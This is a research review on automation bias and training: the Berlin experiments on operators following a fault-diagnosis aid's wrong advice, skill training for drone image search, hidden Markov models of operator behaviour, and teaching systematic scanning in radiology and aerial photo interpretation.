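Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, looked for such changes in a much larger sample of 88 engineering students. Their version of AFIRA also carried out the repair once the operator confirmed its diagnosis. The students first learned to manage faults by hand and had to pass a 45-minute test. They then practised briefly with AFIRA, which made no errors at this stage, and were told that it was highly reliable but not perfect and that they should always cross-check it.

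AFIRA misdiagnosed the first fault of the session for half the students. All the students then saw a run of correct diagnoses, either five over half an hour or 20 over two hours, followed by a wrong one. The researchers told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks, so nobody could guess when the session would end. The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
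|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| Wrong diagnosis at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

This is the best evidence in the series that experiencing a failure reduces commission errors as well as complacency, but it is fragile. Reichenbach and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which gives a p-value of about 0.02, but Fisher's exact test gives 0.049. If one more student who had experienced an earlier failure of the aid had made the error, neither test would have reached the usual significance threshold.

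A single early failure also had a lasting effect on checking. Over the two-hour sessions, students who had seen AFIRA fail opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify its correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others. The students who had not seen it fail therefore skipped about three times as many of the necessary checks. The difference showed no sign of narrowing from one block to the next.

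The students' stated trust dropped sharply after the early failure and then recovered slowly, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one. Anyone who evaluated the training by questionnaire would have thought its effect was wearing off, even though the students went on checking almost everything. The formula predicts their trust over time fairly well, but not their behaviour. Perhaps the early failure got them into a routine that they had no particular reason to drop within two hours.

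Reichenbach and colleagues concluded that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust. The checking data support this conclusion, but the error counts support it less clearly. After half an hour, participants who had experienced an early failure had made no errors, compared with six among those who had not. After two hours, the counts were two and three. These numbers are too small to establish whether the protection had lasted or faded.

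The researchers had also expected long runs of success to make people careless. They describe two feedback loops. In one, correct advice builds trust, so the operator checks less, and when nothing bad happens, checks even less. In the other, a failure reverses the process. But students who saw 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one made no more errors than those who saw five (five errors against six). Two hours may be too short for carelessness to develop. Manzey and colleagues, who report the same experiment alongside another, point out that in real work such effects develop over months and years.

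### Checking everything and still following the wrong advice

So far, exposing trainees to the aid's failures seems to get them to open more readings. The Berlin logs show that commission errors often have causes other than failing to look, contrary to what Skitka inferred from her written scenarios, so opening more readings is not enough to prevent them all.

In Manzey and colleagues' other experiment, 56 engineering students worked with one of three versions of AFIRA or with no aid. The simplest version only gave a diagnosis, another added recommended actions, and the most automated also carried them out once the student agreed. AFIRA diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, with no reliable difference between the versions. The fault was not especially hard, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified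 it.

AFIRA still improved diagnosis overall. Students with the aid correctly diagnosed almost 100% of the other faults, compared with 91% for students without it. Over all 19 faults, that works out to about 98% against 91%. On these figures, AFIRA would have to be wrong on about one fault in five before its users did worse than people working alone, even if they never learned from its mistakes.

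The students also checked diligently, opening on average 93.5% of the readings necessary to verify a diagnosis. Most of what they stopped checking over time was useful but not essential. They skipped necessary steps mainly when a check took more work. Checks that needed only two readings were 97.6% complete, compared with 91.1% for checks that also required intervening in the plant and watching the result. With the most automated version, students tended to open the readings but skip the interventions.

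Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to refute it. While AFIRA was right, they spent about as long on each reading as the students who caught the error. When it was wrong, the students who caught the error slowed down sharply, as people do when they notice conflicting information, while those who followed AFIRA continued at their usual pace.

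This suggests that they looked at the readings without taking them in, as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* apparently did with the codes on their GPS receiver. But they might instead have noticed the contradiction and quickly dismissed it. To find out which, the researchers stopped the simulation in the 88-student experiment as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown.

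Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis, six of them without checking everything they needed to. Of the five who had checked everything, only one could correctly report the evidence against the diagnosis, and he could give no clear reason for ignoring it. Three of the other four said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as AFIRA's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall how two of the readings related to each other. Among the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings.

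The students may instead have misremembered what they saw, since they answered after making a decision and people may recall evidence in a way that fits what they have decided. A student might have seen the low nitrogen flow, dismissed it, and recalled a normal one moments later. Some of the pilots in Mosier and colleagues' simulator study similarly "remembered" cues that had never appeared. The unchanged pace in the other experiment makes inattention the more likely explanation, but four people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

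Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to check it. Bahner and colleagues found a smaller share, about a fifth, among students who checked much less. This difference is roughly what one would expect, because when people open nearly every reading, their remaining errors must mostly come from how they use the readings. A course that has already raised checking to 95% can gain little by asking for more. It would have to teach trainees to predict each reading from the diagnosis before opening it, and to stop if the actual reading differs. The Berlin group did not test such an exercise.

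### Is the first failure the worst?

The case for exposing trainees to an aid's failures relies on the first-failure effect, the idea that people handle an aid's first error especially badly. The missed-alarm experiment supports this most directly. Students who had only heard a warning overlooked 80% of first misses and 22% of second ones. The 88-student experiment found a similar pattern for wrong diagnoses, where 20% of students facing their first one made errors, compared with 5% of those facing their second.

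Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, examined which kind of first failure is more harmful. Their participants also ran a process-control simulation. Those with an aid saw it perform perfectly for several trials before it failed without warning, either by giving no advice (one group) or by giving wrong advice (another). A control group never had an aid.

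The aid made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload while it worked, but all three got worse when it failed. Missing advice mainly slowed people down and reduced their accuracy only a little, whereas wrong advice reduced it much more. This is probably because operators who get no diagnosis can see that they still need to find the fault, while those who get a wrong one think it has been found. If an instructor has time to rehearse only one failure of a diagnostic aid, this result favours rehearsing a wrong diagnosis. It doesn't show whether the same holds for alarms that fail to sound, since operators may then not know that there is a fault.

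The result also provides limited evidence about the first-failure effect. Comparing two kinds of first failure with unaided work can show that a first failure harms performance, but showing that it does more harm than later failures requires measuring performance on a later failure too.

In the missed-alarm experiment, however, the wrong diagnosis was AFIRA's third failure of the session, and most students still followed it. The first failure of a particular function seems to matter more than the first failure overall. The share of people who followed AFIRA's first wrong diagnosis ranged from 74% in that experiment to 43% in the comparison of the three versions and 20% among the 44 students in the largest experiment who had experienced no earlier failure. The procedures differed in several ways, so it's hard to say why the rates differed, but a trainer can't assume that most operators will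 follow the first wrong diagnosis.

If the effect comes from growing confidence, the length of the run of successes should also matter, but within two hours it did not. The experiments do show a drop from the first failure to the second. It is plausible that months of good service make the first failure worse, but these sessions were too short to test that.

### "Cannot be prevented by training or instructions"

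*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey's review, appeared in 2010, four years after the first Berlin results on failure exposure, which Manzey also co-authored. The review concludes that "simple practice" cannot overcome complacency, which leaves open whether more demanding practice could. Its conclusion about automation bias is more sweeping and rules out training of any kind as a remedy.

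The Berlin data support the claim if "prevented" means eliminated. After experiencing missed alarms in training, two of 11 students still overlooked the next one. After seeing a wrong diagnosis, two of 44 still accepted another. No experiment in the series reliably reduced errors to zero. Some students looked at the relevant information without taking it in, which suggests that some errors will remain even with near-perfect checking.

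Training did reduce errors in these experiments, although many readers will take the review's sentence to mean that it makes no useful difference. Experience of missed alarms reduced the share of students who overlooked the next one from eight in ten to two in 11. The review counts omission errors as a form of automation bias, so its claim covers this result, which was already published in 2008. The 88-student experiment later found a similar reduction in commission errors. In 2012 Manzey and colleagues wrote that direct experience of failures "may provide an effective countermeasure" for automation bias, which is hard to reconcile with a flat statement that training cannot prevent it.

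The verdict is better supported for instructions. All participants in the Berlin experiments were told that AFIRA could fail and that they should check it, yet many followed it anyway. But every group received this warning, so the experiments cannot show that it had no effect. They do show that people who have been warned still benefit from seeing a failure. The airline crews who did not respond to a briefing had received only words and prompts, so their result is not evidence against exposing trainees to failures.

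A warning leaves much of the bias in place, but experiencing a particular failure makes people less likely to be caught by the same kind of failure soon afterwards. The experiments don't show how long this protection lasts in practice. The participants were students who met failures far more often than most operators do, and even in the longest test only about two hours separated one wrong diagnosis from the next. An operator trained in January may not face a real failure until the following winter.

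## Drone image search with automated target recognition: the effect of skill training

The students in the main Berlin experiments all learned to manage faults by hand before they used AFIRA, so the results don't show whether that practice helped them catch its errors. According to Duke University's *Experimental Overview*, the protocol for a drone-flying study, the US Department of Defense typically sends drone pilots to a general flight school, where they learn to control an aircraft directly, and then trains them on a particular system. Software has since taken over much of that direct control, but skill-based training may still be worth its cost if it helps people notice when the software is wrong.

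In *The Impact of Increasing Autonomy on Training Requirements*, Cummings, Huang and colleagues (2019) tested how skill-based training affected operators who searched drone images for targets with varying amounts of automation. Some operators had the training first and others did not. At the lowest level of automation, operators searched the images themselves. At the highest, a target-recognition algorithm presented its best estimate of a possible target, which was occasionally wrong.

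The training made no difference to search time. Novices who had the training and used the automated search misclassified more targets, which the researchers took as a sign of automation bias. More experienced operators made significantly fewer misclassifications when the algorithm erred.

The result for novices is the opposite of what an employer would hope for. In the formula for the value of a check, skill-based training should raise d, the chance that a check finds the error. But a novice who accepts the algorithm's choice at a glance, without checking it, gains nothing from a higher d.

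The number of misclassified targets is also an uncertain measure of automation bias, because it includes errors from rejecting correct suggestions as well as from accepting wrong ones. The finding on experienced operators is easier to interpret because it concerns the cases in which the algorithm erred. However, experimenters cannot randomly assign experience, and people who have spent years on a task may have been good at it from the start.

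Natural ability does seem to matter in this kind of work. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine Collaborative Search* had people look for small targets with and without a deep-learning detector, and compared observers by sensitivity, or how well they could tell targets from other things. The detector reduced false alarms on average for observers of both high and low sensitivity, but how much it improved overall performance depended on their sensitivity. One guess about why the trained novices did worse is that a short course made them feel more capable without raising their sensitivity by much. Another is that it made them more grateful for the algorithm, if they had just spent an hour searching without it.

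The training may have made people more efficient even though it had no effect on search time. Trained operators might have searched faster and spent the time they saved on checking, which would leave the total unchanged.

### A cue that is easy to follow

Practice at searching may also teach the wrong skill. Searching an image by hand requires finding the target among many objects, while checking an algorithm's suggestion requires examining one object closely and being willing to reject it.

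In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues measured how badly people explore alternatives before accepting automated recommendations. Fifty-six psychology students wore a headset that overlaid graphics on their view of a room. On each trial they studied a picture of one object for five seconds, then searched for it among 48 toy-brick objects on a shelf, on tables and on the floor. They searched without help and with three kinds of cue: an arrow that pointed to the object, a small map that marked its position, and an icon that kept its picture in view.

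For half the students, the cue was wrong on two of every 12 trials (17%). On those trials the target was absent, and the arrow or map indicated a lookalike that differed from it in two features, such as colour and shape. The correct response was to report that the target was not there. The instructions warned these students that the cues might not be reliable.

The table shows how often they were correct. The last column combines the first two, weighted by the ten right cues and two wrong ones.

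| | Cue right | Cue wrong | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% | 76% |
| Icon | 80% | 43% | 74% |
| No cue | – | – | 65% |

(In one place the paper gives 57% as the share of correct answers with a wrong icon, but that appears to be the share of errors.) When the cues were wrong, the map gave almost the same results as the arrow. The students did best with the arrow when it was right and followed it most uncritically when it was wrong, but it was still slightly better than the icon overall. If the accuracy figures stayed the same, the icon would become the better cue once the cues were wrong on about 23% of trials. In practice the figures would probably shift, because people rely less on a cue that fails more often.

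A simple model of search explains the arrow's appeal. If a person inspects objects one at a time and finds the target halfway through on average, then

search time = a + nT / 2

where n is the number of objects, T the time to inspect one, and a the time to confirm the choice and respond. Warden and colleagues estimate T at about 0.4 seconds, so inspecting half of the 48 objects takes nearly ten seconds. An arrow cuts this to a single inspection. The icon saves much less, because the person still has to search, and the students were actually slower with it than with no cue at all.

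The icon also let students compare the object in front of them with a picture, while those who followed the arrow had to rely on a memory several seconds old. Some errors with the arrow may therefore have come from forgetting rather than from trusting it. Warden and colleagues used the error rate of unaided students, about 30%, to allow for ordinary mistakes, and attributed most of the remaining errors to automation bias. But the unaided rate came mostly from trials in which the target was present. People without a cue might also have chosen a lookalike when the target was absent, perhaps quite often.

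The students slowed down when the cue was wrong, even with the arrow, so at least some of them hesitated. A course could build on that hesitation by having trainees compare suggested targets, many of them lookalikes, with reference pictures. This would train them to check suggestions, not to search by hand. Warden and colleagues did not test any training.

The paper also describes an earlier study in which soldiers used cues that were right 85% of the time. Cues shown as an arrow in a headset helped more than cues on a hand-held display when they were right and did more harm when they were wrong. Soldiers who used the headset also detected fewer of the other high-priority threats, which no cue had marked. A good cue can therefore increase omission errors as well as commission errors, and practice with lookalikes would not reduce the omission errors.

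### Inferring an operator's strategy from a log

Error counts don't show what operators were doing before they went wrong, so Cummings and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model to their operators' behaviour. The model uses a person's recorded actions to infer an underlying state that can't be observed directly, such as searching carefully or going along with the algorithm.

Boussemart, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Supervised vs Unsupervised Learning for Operator State Modeling in Unmanned Vehicle Settings*, set out how the method works. The model contains three sets of probabilities: that the person starts in each state, that the person moves from one state to another, and that each state produces each possible action. It assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. The probability of a particular series of states s and actions o is then

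π(s₁) × b(o₁ | s₁) × a(s₁→s₂) × b(o₂ | s₂) × …

where π is the probability of the starting state, a the probability of a move between states, and b the probability of an action in a given state. Adding this up over every possible series of states gives the likelihood of the actions in the log.

An invented example shows how an analyst can infer an operator's state from the actions. Suppose the operator is always in one of two states. In the first, 80% of actions are zooming in on the image and 20% are accepting the algorithm's suggestion. In the second, the percentages are reversed. The operator stays in the same state from one action to the next 90% of the time, and is equally likely to start in either. The probability that the operator is in the second state is 80% after one acceptance and 92% after two in a row. If the operator then zooms in, it falls to 56%.

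In a real study, researchers don't know these probabilities at the start and usually estimate them with the Baum–Welch algorithm. It begins with arbitrary values and uses them to estimate how likely the person was to be in each state at each moment. It then recalculates the probabilities from those estimates, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. The result is the best fit near the starting values, so different starting values may lead to a better one.

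The analyst also has to choose the number of states. More states always allow a closer fit, so Boussemart and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises complexity:

BIC = −2 log L + P log K

L is the likelihood, P is the number of probabilities to estimate and K is the number of observations. The model with the lowest score is chosen. With eight possible actions, a two-state model has 17 probabilities to estimate and a four-state model has 43. For a log of 1,000 actions, the 26 extra probabilities add about 180 to the score, so the four-state model scores lower only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 90.

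Alternatively, an expert can label the states in advance. Boussemart and colleagues compared the two approaches on data from a simulation in which one person controlled several uncrewed vehicles, and got better models without the expert's labels. They argued that an expert can't know what an operator is thinking, so the labels introduce the expert's own biases. Some of this problem remains without labels, because a person still has to interpret the numbered states that the algorithm returns. For example, a state full of quick acceptances could reflect blind reliance or an expert operator recognising easy targets.

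The same difficulty affects a newer use of these models. French, Cummings and colleagues (2024) propose using them to detect when trainees have reached expert proficiency, which could save training time. If the experts have grown used to accepting a reliable aid, a trainee could be judged proficient by accepting it too.

### Searching downward and exploring first

Instructors can use a model of this kind to decide what to teach. If the log records which part of an image an operator examines, the model might show that the more accurate operators start at the top and work down, and that they look around the image before accepting the algorithm's choice, while others accept it straight away. An instructor could then teach two rules: search from top to bottom, and look around the image before accepting the algorithm's choice.

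In their abstract, Cummings and colleagues say the model gave new insights for "improved training protocols" but do not list them, and neither rule appears there. Their experiment varied the amount of automation and whether people had skill-based training, so it cannot show whether either rule works, even if the model suggested the rules. Accurate operators might search downward because they are experienced, in which case teaching novices the habit would not give them the ability behind it. Testing the rules would require assigning some trainees to learn them and others not to.

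The first rule may not change much. Warden and colleagues' students took an average of 13.4 seconds to find objects on the shelf, 13.7 seconds on the tables and 15.3 seconds on the floor. This suggests that they already searched partly from top to bottom without instruction, although the researchers thought that some may have started in the middle and worked outward. Objects on the floor may also have been harder to see. Direction has no obvious importance in an image taken from above, so any benefit would presumably come from covering the whole image in a regular order. *Training Techniques For Visual Search In Complex Task Environments* compared this approach with other kinds of search training for drone operators.

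Exploring before accepting has a clearer rationale, since a target that the algorithm missed would be elsewhere in the image. But exploring takes time, and operators have to judge when it is worthwhile. *Operator choice modeling for collaborative UAV visual search tasks* examined a related choice, in which operators searching images from several drones could set an image aside and look at it again later. This option could improve detection and shorten average search times, but the results suggested that operators might need help to use it well. Operators who are simply told to explore may also need help deciding when to do so.

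### Learning to fly by hand as well

The same research group found another case in which extra training seemed to do harm, this time in flying a drone. Duke University planned an experiment in which 36 people would fly a drone through a mock-up of an earthquake-damaged nuclear reactor building, read a control panel and bring the drone back. After reading the panel, they would hear an explosion and find their entry route closed.

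The first group learned to fly with on-screen joysticks and used them for the mission. The second learned both joystick control and supervisory control, in which the operator places waypoints on a map and the drone flies between them, but flew the mission with waypoints. The third learned only supervisory control. The researchers expected the second and third groups to do equally well in normal conditions, but expected the second to do better when something went wrong because it had learned to control the drone more finely.

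Kim (2018) reports in *The Impact of Skill-based Training Across Different Levels of Autonomy* that the third group outperformed the first, as expected, but the people who had learned both methods did unexpectedly poorly. Kim concluded that additional training can degrade skills people already have.

Interference between habits is a plausible explanation. Someone who has just learned to steer continuously may keep intervening when they should wait for the drone to reach its waypoint. *The Impact of Different Levels of Autonomy and Training*, by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, offers some support for this. In its hidden Markov models of the operators' behaviour, people with both kinds of training appeared less able to choose the right control action at the right time than people trained only in supervisory control. Mode confusion, in which an operator acts as if a system were in a different mode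 from the one it is in, is possible but less plausible, because the second group used only the waypoint interface in this mission and so did not switch between modes.

Overconfidence could produce similar results. People who have completed a longer course may plan less carefully and take more risks, especially as the protocol offered a $100 prize for the fastest successful flight. Overconfidence should cause quick decisions and more crashes, whereas interference between habits should cause hesitation and unnecessary commands. Either could cause poor timing. Zhou and colleagues left the role of trust to future work, so there is little direct evidence for overconfidence. The second group also had the longest training, and some of its members may have been tired.

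Chance is harder to rule out than any of these. Three equal groups of the 36 people would have 12 each. If ten of those trained only on waypoints completed the mission, compared with six of those trained on both methods, Fisher's exact test would give a two-sided p of 0.19. Zhou and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage even for the waypoint interface over the joysticks, although Kim had described that advantage as the expected result.

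The hidden Markov models can't remove this doubt, since they describe the behaviour of the same few people. *Development and Comparison of Operator Strategy Models* (Zhu, 2021) used a large video game dataset to estimate how much data such a model needs, and found that at least 30 sequences of actions could represent the whole population. One mission from each of 12 people would provide far fewer, though a task unlike the game may require a different number.

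The second and third groups also differed in more than joystick practice, because the protocol gave the second group modules on navigation and emergency handling that the third group did not take. And although the explosion changed the building, the waypoint control kept working, so the people who had learned to fly by hand never had to take over the controls, the situation in which that skill would be most likely to help.

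## Teaching people to scan an image in a fixed order

Searching a drone image from the top down is one form of systematic search. Radiology textbooks prescribe another, and army and factory researchers have tried to teach others. In each, following a set route is meant to keep the person from leaving part of the image unseen. A simple calculation shows how much this should help and when it should make little difference.

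### What order is worth

If a target is hidden in one of an image's N equal cells and each searcher gets N looks, a systematic searcher looks at every cell once. A random searcher picks a cell each time without remembering earlier looks, so some cells get more than one look and others get none. The chance that a given cell gets none is (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as N grows. The random searcher therefore covers about 63% of the image when N is large.

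Looking at a target does not guarantee noticing it. If a look at the target succeeds with probability q, the systematic searcher finds it with probability q. Each of the random searcher's looks finds it with probability q/N, so over N looks

chance of finding the target = 1 − (1 − q/N)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−q)

| A look at the target succeeds | Systematic searcher finds it | Random searcher finds it |
|---|---|---|
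| 100% of the time | 100% | 63% |
| 60% | 60% | 45% |
| 30% | 30% | 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 9.5% |

If people recognise the target in 60% of their looks at it, a random searcher needs about 53% more looks than a systematic one to do as well. Searching in order helps much less when people often miss a target they are looking at. Someone who recognises it 30% of the time becomes four percentage points more likely to find it by searching in order. The same person would gain 19 points by learning to recognise it 60% of the time, while still searching at random. Beginners should therefore benefit more from learning what targets look like than from learning where to look.

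The calculation assumes that the target is equally likely to be anywhere, that each look covers only one cell, that every look at the target has the same chance of success, and that following the route takes no effort. Real searchers deliberately depart from the first assumption by looking where they expect to find something. Suppose that half of an image contains 80% of the targets. A searcher who looks at every cell in that half twice and ignores the rest finds 0.8 × (1 − 0.4²), or 67%, of all targets if the two looks are independent. This is more than the 60% a systematic searcher finds with the same number of looks, although the searcher misses every target in the other half. People also notice things outside the centre of their gaze, so they can cover an image without looking directly at all of it.

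### Chest X-rays

Medical students commonly learn to read a chest X-ray in a fixed order. In *Systematic viewing in radiology*, Kok, Jarodzka and colleagues (2015) tested this practice on 75 second-year students in Maastricht who had no clinical experience with chest X-rays. Each student watched one of three versions of a half-hour video on the basics and on how eight diseases appear. One group learned to inspect the windpipe, the roots of the lungs, the lung lining and diaphragm, the outline of the heart, the lung zones, and then soft tissue and bone. A second group learned to divide the image mentally into nine segments and inspect each one. The third group was told to look at whatever attracted their attention and not to be systematic. After practising on five images, the students clicked on every abnormality they could find in 22 X-rays, which contained 54, while an eye tracker recorded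 where they looked.

To measure order, Kok and colleagues laid a seven-by-seven grid over each X-ray and listed the cells in the order in which the student first looked at them. They counted the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the list for one X-ray into the list for another, and divided the total by the length of the longer list. A student who always took the same route would score 0, and one whose routes had almost nothing in common would score near 1. Coverage was the share of the 49 cells that the student looked at directly.

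| Training | Order score (lower is more systematic) | Coverage | Abnormalities found | Average time before first looking at an abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 0.87 | 64.6% | 45% | 12.0 s |
| Full coverage | 0.89 | 66.7% | 39% | 10.6 s |
| Non-systematic | 0.89 | 59.7% | 47% | 6.7 s |

The students who learned the fixed order became only slightly more systematic. The score may understate how well they followed the list, since a student can go from heart to lungs as instructed and still visit the cells within a lung in a different order each time. Kok and colleagues also found that students did not always keep to the method they had learned, especially when an abnormality was clearly visible. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a half-hour lesson better than it tests the fixed order itself.

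Coverage was about five points higher with the fixed order than with the non-systematic approach. This difference of two or three cells was not statistically significant, and the students did not find more abnormalities. Those taught to cover the whole image had the highest coverage but found the fewest abnormalities, about four fewer than the non-systematic group. Dividing the image into squares may have distracted them because the squares cut across the anatomy.

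The students in the non-systematic group covered less of each X-ray than either searcher in the calculation would have. They spent an average of 47 seconds on each one, and the eyes move two or three times a second, so they had time for roughly 120 looks at 49 cells. A random searcher with that many looks would cover about 90% of the grid, but the students covered 60%. Even if they spent part of the time clicking, they had enough looks to cover everything, so they must have returned repeatedly to some areas and skipped others, perhaps sensibly for the margins.

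People also fail to report many abnormalities that they have looked at. Kok and colleagues cite research in which radiologists looked at abnormalities for up to five seconds, and novices for up to eight, without reporting them. In the formula for the value of a check, d is the chance that the check finds the error. It equals the chance of looking in the right place multiplied by the chance of recognising what is there, and a scanning order can raise only the chance of looking in the right place.

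*Lifelong learning in radiology* (van Geel, 2020) reports a similar trial with 60 final-year students, since second-year students may have known too little to benefit from a fixed order. The students read ten X-rays, watched either the fixed-order or the non-systematic video, and read ten more, with no time limit. The fixed-order group adopted the pattern more clearly this time, and its order score went from 0.89 to 0.85 while the other group's stayed at 0.89. Coverage rose by seven points in the fixed-order group and six in the other. The share of abnormalities found rose from 45% to 50% in the fixed-order group and from 43% to 47% in the other.

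Learning an order therefore added about one percentage point to the improvement in detection. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6 to +9 points, so a modest benefit is still possible. The trial also cannot show how much either video taught the students, because the second set of X-rays was different and may have been easier.

The fixed order may have had a drawback. Students in that group wrongly marked healthy tissue on about 55% of X-rays both before and after the lesson, while the other group's figure fell from 47% to 40%. Van Geel reports that the two groups' changes did not differ significantly, but the statistic given is the same as the one for abnormalities found and does not fit the averages, so it may be a copying error. The trial by Kok and colleagues points the other way, since its fixed-order group wrongly marked healthy tissue least often,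 though the difference was not significant.

In a more encouraging trial by Auffermann and colleagues, physician-assistant trainees who learned a search pattern detected more lung nodules than a control group. However, van Geel points out that the control group had less teaching on chest X-rays, which could explain the difference. Auffermann and colleagues did not measure whether the trainees followed the pattern or covered more of the image.

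Experts tend to look in a more consistent order. In a separate experiment, Kok and colleagues compared nine radiologists with 11 final-year students on five normal X-rays. The radiologists were more systematic (0.85 against 0.89, where lower is more systematic) but looked at only 50% of the cells, compared with 63% for the students, and took less than half as long. They correctly called 91% of the images normal, compared with 75% for the students, although the differences in accuracy fell just short of significance. Because all the images were normal, the experiment can't show whether the radiologists' narrower search would have made them miss abnormalities. Their consistency may also be a result of their expertise rather than a cause.

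Questionnaires would give a misleading picture of whether people scan images in a fixed order. Most radiologists, residents and medical students say they do, according to research that Kok and colleagues cite, but studies that recorded their eye movements did not find a fixed order.

### More targets, and more false ones

The strongest evidence that teaching a search pattern helps people find more comes from the US Army. Powers, Brainard and colleagues (1973), in *Training Techniques for Rapid Target Detection*, trained 32 recent graduates of the army's image interpretation course to find trucks, tanks, tents and trailers in aerial photographs. They split the trainees into four groups of eight. One group learned to scan from left to right and top to bottom, as in reading. Another learned a "tactical" pattern that followed roads, rivers, valleys and ridges, where targets were likely to be.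 The other two groups searched freely, one under pressure to work fast.

This training was much more intensive than a half-hour video. The trainees did 34 practice cycles. In each cycle, the two groups learning a pattern saw a photograph lit up one segment at a time, for a fifth of a second or less, and reported whether it contained targets. They then searched whole photographs with a guiding overlay, and finally without one.

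In the test afterward, trainees who had learned a pattern found about one more target per photograph, out of an average of 12, than those who searched freely, and took about as long. But they also reported about four more objects per photograph that were not targets. This trade-off is worthwhile only if missing a target does more than four times as much harm as a false report. The trainees may have covered more of each photograph, or they may just have become more willing to report what they saw. Counts of reports don't show which happened, or whether the trainees kept to the pattern.

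The tactical pattern took longer than scanning from left to right and produced more false reports. By the calculation it should have done well, because it resembles looking twice at the likely half of an image, but the calculation counts only missed targets, not false reports. Powers and colleagues suggest that puddles, oil and shadows made dark patches on the roads that looked like vehicles. They also suspect that people accept weaker evidence for a target when they are looking where they expect one.

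Powers and colleagues had more success teaching interpreters what to ignore. In a supplementary study, they described common false reports and had the interpreters practise avoiding them. False reports fell by half, with no loss of correct detections, and the time per image fell by more than 20%.

Teaching people what the target looks like also worked best in a drone simulation. In *Training Techniques For Visual Search In Complex Task Environments*, Guznov, Matthews, Warm and Pfahler (2017) assigned people to one of four groups: training on the target's appearance, training on the appearance of cues, training on scanning the visual field, or a control group. Everyone then searched for targets during a 30-minute simulated flight. Those trained on the target's appearance found more targets and raised fewer false alarms than the control group. Guznov and colleagues describe scanning and cue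 training as "moderately effective".

The calculation predicts this ranking for people who are still learning to recognise the target. However, a second task reduced performance only after target training. Supervisory controllers usually have several tasks, so the advantage of target training may be smaller at work. Performance after scanning training may not have dropped because following a route takes less thought than judging an object, or because there was less of an advantage to lose. Hits and false alarms measure only what people found, so they can't show whether scanning training changed where people looked.

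### A cursor that leads the eye

Industrial researchers have tried to get inspectors to search systematically by showing them where to look. Koenig, Gramopadhye and Melloy (2002), in *Use of job aid to promote systematic search*, describe a pointer that traces a systematic path across the search area. They write that such pointers had already improved inspection, but only under a limited range of conditions. Their study varied the complexity of the task.

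The case for searching in a fixed order is stronger in defect inspection than in radiology. *Training for Systematic Search Using a Job Aid* cites mathematical models and experiments in which systematic search found defects best. One likely reason is that a defect in a uniform surface could be almost anywhere, as the models assume, whereas anatomy helps guide the search of a chest X-ray.

A moving pointer makes the search pattern easy to adopt, and inspectors should cover the whole image as long as their eyes keep up. Whether they find more defects then depends partly on the pointer's speed. If it moves too slowly, it wastes time, and if it moves too fast, it leaves an area before the inspector has recognised a defect there. *Training for Systematic Search Using a Job Aid* therefore used the pointer to look for the best search speed or range of speeds.

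But better inspection while the pointer is on the screen shows only that the pointer works as an aid. It counts as training only if inspectors keep following the route after the pointer is gone. *Can we Train Humans to be Systematic Inspectors?* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 16 people either to train with a cursor or to practise with instructions on systematic search. Because both groups learned about systematic search, the experiment can compare ways of teaching an order but cannot show whether following one is better than searching freely. With only about eight people in each group, it would also detect only a large difference.

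### Eye tracking in drone simulators

Eye tracking could show whether drone operators adopt a scanning pattern and whether their coverage improves, but recent simulator studies have used novices and haven't taught them a pattern. *Cognitive Mechanisms in Drone Delivery Interaction Interfaces* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 32 undergraduates with less than two hours' drone experience. Some received a three-minute video and a five-minute tutorial, which had no significant effect on how long they took to complete tasks.

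In the hardest part of the test, the trained students spent 77% of their looking time on the main flight view, compared with 70% for the untrained ones, but Zhang and colleagues did not find this difference statistically significant. If the difference is real, the training concentrated the students' attention on one area, whereas a scanning pattern is supposed to spread it out. Either could be an improvement, depending on where the important information is, so a change in eye movements is hard to interpret without also measuring what people noticed.

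A drone's camera log can measure coverage more cheaply. Reddy, Richards and Izzetoglu, in *Evaluation of UAS Operator Training During Search and Surveillance Tasks*, recorded which ground the camera covered as nine novices each searched for 18 targets over three training sessions. They mainly compared brain activity between people who found many targets and people who found few. They counted a target as found if it fell within the camera's view while the operator was zoomed in closely, so an operator who zoomed in on a red bus without noticing it would have received credit for finding it. A training school that used this measure could mistake better coverage for better detection.

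### When an algorithm has already marked the image

None of these training studies had people work with an automated adviser, so they don't directly show whether a scanning pattern reduces automation bias. What we can infer from them depends on the kind of error.

The case for scanning is strongest for omission errors. If an algorithm marks 90 of 100 targets and an operator looks only at the marks, the operator misses the other ten. If a look at a target succeeds 60% of the time, one systematic pass over the rest of each image would find six of them, and a random search with the same number of looks would find about four and a half. Most of the benefit therefore comes from searching the unmarked area at all, and once operators do that, teaching them a particular order adds less. A fixed order might still help get them to search that area, because a route that crosses the whole image makes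 it obvious when they have stopped early.

The radiology trials give reason to doubt that operators would keep to a fixed scanning pattern. Students in Kok and colleagues' study were especially likely to depart from the pattern when an abnormality was easy to see, and an algorithm's marks are designed to be easy to see. Marks can also draw attention away from unmarked targets, as the soldiers' headset cues did. Operators may therefore find the pattern hardest to follow in images the algorithm has marked.

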